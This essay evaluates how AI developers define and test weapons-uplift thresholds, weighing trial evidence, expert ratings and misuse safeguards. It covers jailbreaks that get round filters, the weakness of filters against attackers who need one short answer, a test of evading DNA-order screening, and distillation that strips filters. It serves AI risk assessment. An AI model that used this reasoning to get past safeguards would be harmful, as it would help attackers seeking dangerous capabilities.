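The amount of help needed to cross a threshold matters most for an inability argument. Suppose Actor Y, who lacks steps B and D, is a team that would normally recruit a specialist to do both. A model that supplies only B helps Y significantly, so it arguably crosses the old threshold, but it does not cross the new one because Y still needs the specialist for D. When Anthropic said that a model had not crossed the old threshold, its claim was therefore close to the missing-step claim. Under the new wording, the same statement is the gap-closing claim for a single actor.

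Anthropic calls the change a clarification of its original intent, but in the policy's list of changes it calls the same edit a revision. It believes that its past arguments for "not crossed" would work under either wording. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a commentary on the system card, calls the change a weakening of the policy. Mowshowitz objects that no other kind of help now counts, and that Anthropic presumes that scarce expertise is the only bottleneck. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also describes the change as a revision, one that makes the threshold harder to cross.

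Mowshowitz slightly overstates his criticism when he calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross. The new threshold counts weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, whereas the old one counted only far worse weapons. A model that could replace a specialist in developing one of the less destructive weapons would cross the new threshold but not the old one. But he is right that the new threshold is harder to cross in the kind of help it requires.

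The difference mattered within weeks, when Anthropic judged in June that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such a model would seem to cross a threshold of significant help to threat actors, unless the weapons in question are less destructive than the old standard required.

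There are still good reasons for the new wording. Almost any strong research assistant gives a team of biologists significant help, so the old threshold might soon have applied to every leading model, without singling out the most dangerous. The old wording also left open what kind of help to test for. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledged that the company had not yet developed detailed accounts of which kinds of AI help were most likely to matter for novel weapons. The new wording gives testers a definite comparison to make, between a team that has a specialist and a team that has the model instead. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the August report, Mowshowitz accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering no other.

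The weak point is the assumption that these teams fail because they lack scarce expertise. This claim about bottlenecks needs its own evidence. A team might instead fail because it runs out of time, organises the work badly, or cannot get a laboratory procedure to work reliably. A model that solved one of these problems could rescue the project without replacing any world-leading specialist.

Anthropic could remove much of the suspicion by reporting its results under both the old and new wordings for a year or so after it changes a threshold. This would take little extra work, because the tests would be the same. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and readers could use the two sets of results to see when that had happened.

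### Wording at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds omit different parts of the table. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws.

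This wording specifies steps but no actor. Discovering flaws is a bottleneck for Actor X, the network administrator, but not for a state that employs people to do it full-time, so OpenAI has to decide which actors' bottlenecks count. The reference to scaling is a strength because it covers attackers who can already do every step. A claim that attackers lack a step would not cover them.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework specifies a type of actor but no steps. A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. Because the threshold is based on expected harm, a model can cross it through small gains at several steps. But to apply the threshold strictly, Google DeepMind would need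 to estimate that harm, which is especially hard in biology.

### The evidence that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace a specialist

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross the novel-weapons threshold.

Automated tests gave this conclusion little support. In one, the model had two hours to study measurements of RNA sequences and design better sequences. It beat at least three-quarters of 57 human participants, whom Anthropic describes as being from the leading edge of the American job market in the field. When Anthropic gave the model reports on eight earlier attempts, a larger budget and up to 24 hours, its scores improved on every measure. A team with millions of dollars could afford these resources and much more.

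Anthropic regards such tests as necessary but not sufficient, and it relied heavily on what people found when they worked with the model. Experts in biology and chemistry tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 to 4. A 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, and no expert has yet given one to any Anthropic model. The median score in biology was 2.

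A rating of 2 on Anthropic's scale means the model saves an expert meaningful time and "fills gaps in adjacent domains". Anthropic's ratings therefore suggest that the missing-step claim is false for trained biologists, and that only the narrower claim about replacing a specialist could be true.

The chemistry ratings came from very few experts. Two considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. If one in three chemists would find a use for the model that merits a 4, a panel of three would miss that use about 30% of the time. The disagreement also suggests that the score depends heavily on how the expert uses the model.

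A planning exercise with harmless aims came closer to testing the threshold itself. Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group paired five PhD biologists with people skilled at using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist, and the other three had a general microbiologist.

The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the Frontier Design Group that generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario, though specialists kept a modest advantage in spotting small technical problems.

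This is evidence against the inability claim, at least for planning, but it is weak. There were only five teams, nobody carried out the plans, and the specialists may have been well short of world-leading. All five teams also had the model, so the exercise cannot show how much it contributed to the generalists' success. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but people can misjudge what they could have done alone.

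Anthropic gives four reasons for still concluding "not crossed":

- The model rarely has new ideas. It recombines published knowledge well, but people said that it did not supply ideas they lacked.
- It has poor strategic judgement. It accepts the user's framing of a problem, and its plans are too optimistic until someone challenges them.
- It sometimes misrepresents what published research found.
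- It gives unhedged estimates, and its laboratory plans can ignore limits on space or staff.

These weaknesses matter most for a team that cannot notice them. According to Anthropic, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. That supports the claim about a team without a specialist, but the model could be much more useful to a team that has one. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mowshowitz's review of the system card, describes a consensus that the model can do most steps but leaves narrow gaps. A well-funded team might fill a narrow gap by hiring an ordinary specialist rather than one of the few hundred best.

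Most of the people who probed the model used an earlier version that Anthropic had trained not to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic suspects that this version showed the weaknesses more strongly than the final model does. It says it easily found similar weaknesses in the final model, but that the difference between the versions modestly lowers its confidence. Better prompts and software reduced some of the weaknesses, although the model still lacked new ideas.

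Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons depends heavily on the judgement of a few experts whom the company chose, so an outside check would help. METR tested the model's ability to do AI research before release, but Anthropic did not report a comparable outside assessment of the weapons conclusion.

In November 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

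### Trials that summarise a group

For earlier models, Anthropic also relied on trials in which biologists with PhDs attempted a difficult planning task. In one trial, described in the February risk report, participants used Claude Opus 4.6 to help write protocols for reconstructing a virus. Their protocols contained 5.6 critical failures on average. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out dangerous help.

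This rule could miss the participants who did best. If half the participants had made no critical failures and the other half had made four each, the average would have been 2.0, and Anthropic would still have ruled out dangerous help. The actual average was far above 1.8, which makes such a result less likely, but the number of failures in the best protocol would be more informative than the average.

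In April 2026 Anthropic reported two trials with Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. According to *CB Threat Models*, an independent summary of the findings, no participant in the catastrophic scenarios trial produced a plan that expert graders considered both credible to carry out and highly dependent on the model's help.

Requiring both a credible plan and a large overall uplift makes the result harder to interpret. A plan that drew heavily on the model's help but still had one flaw would not count, although another actor might be able to fix that flaw. A credible plan from a skilled participant who needed the model for only one part might not count either, because the overall uplift would look small.

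### From inability to safeguards

When a developer cannot rule out that a model supplies a step, it can still argue that safeguards will keep the actor from getting that help. Anthropic switched to this argument for known weapons in 2025, when it assessed Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Participants in a trial had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, either with the internet alone or with a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, and its biosecurity staff spent three days questioning the models.

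| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for plans (internet only: 25%) | 63% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% |
| Ratio to internet only | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Deloitte's assessment | Substantially higher risk in some parts of the process, with critical errors that would stop many actors | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm |
| Anthropic's decision | Could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards | Could rule it out |

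Opus 4 fell short of the ratio of 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its threshold for stronger safeguards, and all the participants who used Opus 4 made critical failures. A developer that considered only the whole task could have claimed inability on this evidence.

Anthropic was right not to, because with the 13-point margin, the average score could have been 76%, three times the score with the internet alone. Sonnet 4's upper figure of 53% gives a ratio of only 2.1. Deloitte's finding was also about parts of the process, which a score for the whole plan can hide. Anthropic was more cautious here than it later was about novel weapons, where it judged that filling gaps for experts did not cross the threshold.

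The company has since treated every model of similar or greater general ability the same way. In the February report, it said it still did not know how much real risk these models pose, because it is unsure who the attackers would be, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and it can test only proxy tasks.

The safeguards include automatic filters that check requests and answers, vetting for users who need exemptions, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights. With these in place, the developer has to show that the filters work and are switched on, and that the people with exemptions deserve them, instead of showing that the model is bad at a step.

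That evidence can fail in ways that testing the model would not reveal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one example in its headline. Exemptions need particular care because they tend to go to people with advanced skills. In February, Anthropic allowed up to 10,000 exemptions at one large life sciences company. A scientist there may already have a laboratory, training and colleagues, and need only a plan. Vetting reduces the chance that such a person wants to do harm, but the model could be more useful to them than to almost anyone else.

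A company that moves to relying on safeguards also has much less reason to keep measuring what its model can do. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it used the Opus 4 results in place of a new trial. It says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once safeguards are in place. This saves effort, but the company then knows less about what would happen if the safeguards failed. Between February and September, its estimate of the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons rose from "very low but not negligible" to "low, but still not negligible".

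### People who need only a little guidance

Anthropic designed its safeguards on the assumption, set out in the February report, that a non-expert attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) that work on many different questions and keep the answers accurate, and less about those that work only briefly.

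Anthropic acknowledges that this assumption may be wrong, since someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. Its filters are meant to block brief requests too, and many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. But the company says it is less confident in its safeguards if short conversations are enough.

A filter can stop nearly all beginners and still often fail against an actor who lacks only one step, because that actor may need only a short conversation. Suppose that a filter stops each dangerous request with 95% probability, independently of the others, and that the company closes an account after 20 attempts. An actor who needs a single answer has a 64% chance of getting it, while a beginner who needs ten answers has a chance of about one in 90 million of getting them all.

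Real filters are unlikely to behave like this, because requests on the same subject tend to succeed or fail together, and the company might close the account sooner. Even so, the safeguards are weakest against the same actors that a whole-task test is most likely to miss. If one short answer could supply a step, the developer should either show that the filter almost never fails on that subject or find evidence that the model cannot supply the step.

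### What should reopen a cell

A decision about one cell of the table holds only until something relevant changes. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also monitors how long an attacker would need access to a model, how many potential attackers there are, and how complex the route to a weapon is.

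Overall capability is too coarse a measure for deciding when to reopen a cell. Anthropic ran no expert reviews or trials with people on Opus 4.8 because that model was weaker overall than Mythos Preview. But *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that Opus 4.8 did better on two biological tests. One of them measured whether a model can get past the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. On one of its five criteria, Opus 4.8 scored 0.46 and Mythos Preview 0.09. Anthropic has since said it doubts this test is a meaningful proxy, so the result may not matter much. But a model that is weaker overall can still be better at the one step that some actor lacks. A developer should therefore reopen any cell where a new model scores higher, even if its other scores are lower.

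New tools can make a risk decision out of date even if the model hasn't changed. Better prompts and software have already reduced some of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses, so the company should reopen any decision that rests on those weaknesses when someone builds a better way to run the model. It should also do so when specialised biological software becomes available, or when another company releases a model that can do a step this one cannot.

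Evidence about attackers can add a type of actor to the analysis. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication and took them to show state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models. Such developers may already employ the specialists they need, which would put them outside both thresholds. If Weber is right, Anthropic should write a profile for them and test whether its models speed up their work.

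Only one of these cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, and it was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. The copy would not have Anthropic's filters. If it could supply a step, the developer would have to reassess every cell that relied on safeguards for that step.

A company should also reassess those cells when it changes its safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a filter so that it blocks far fewer harmless biology questions. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally triggered on harmful material. To assess the risk from an actor who needs only one answer, Anthropic should also check the borderline questions that the old filter blocked and the new one allows.
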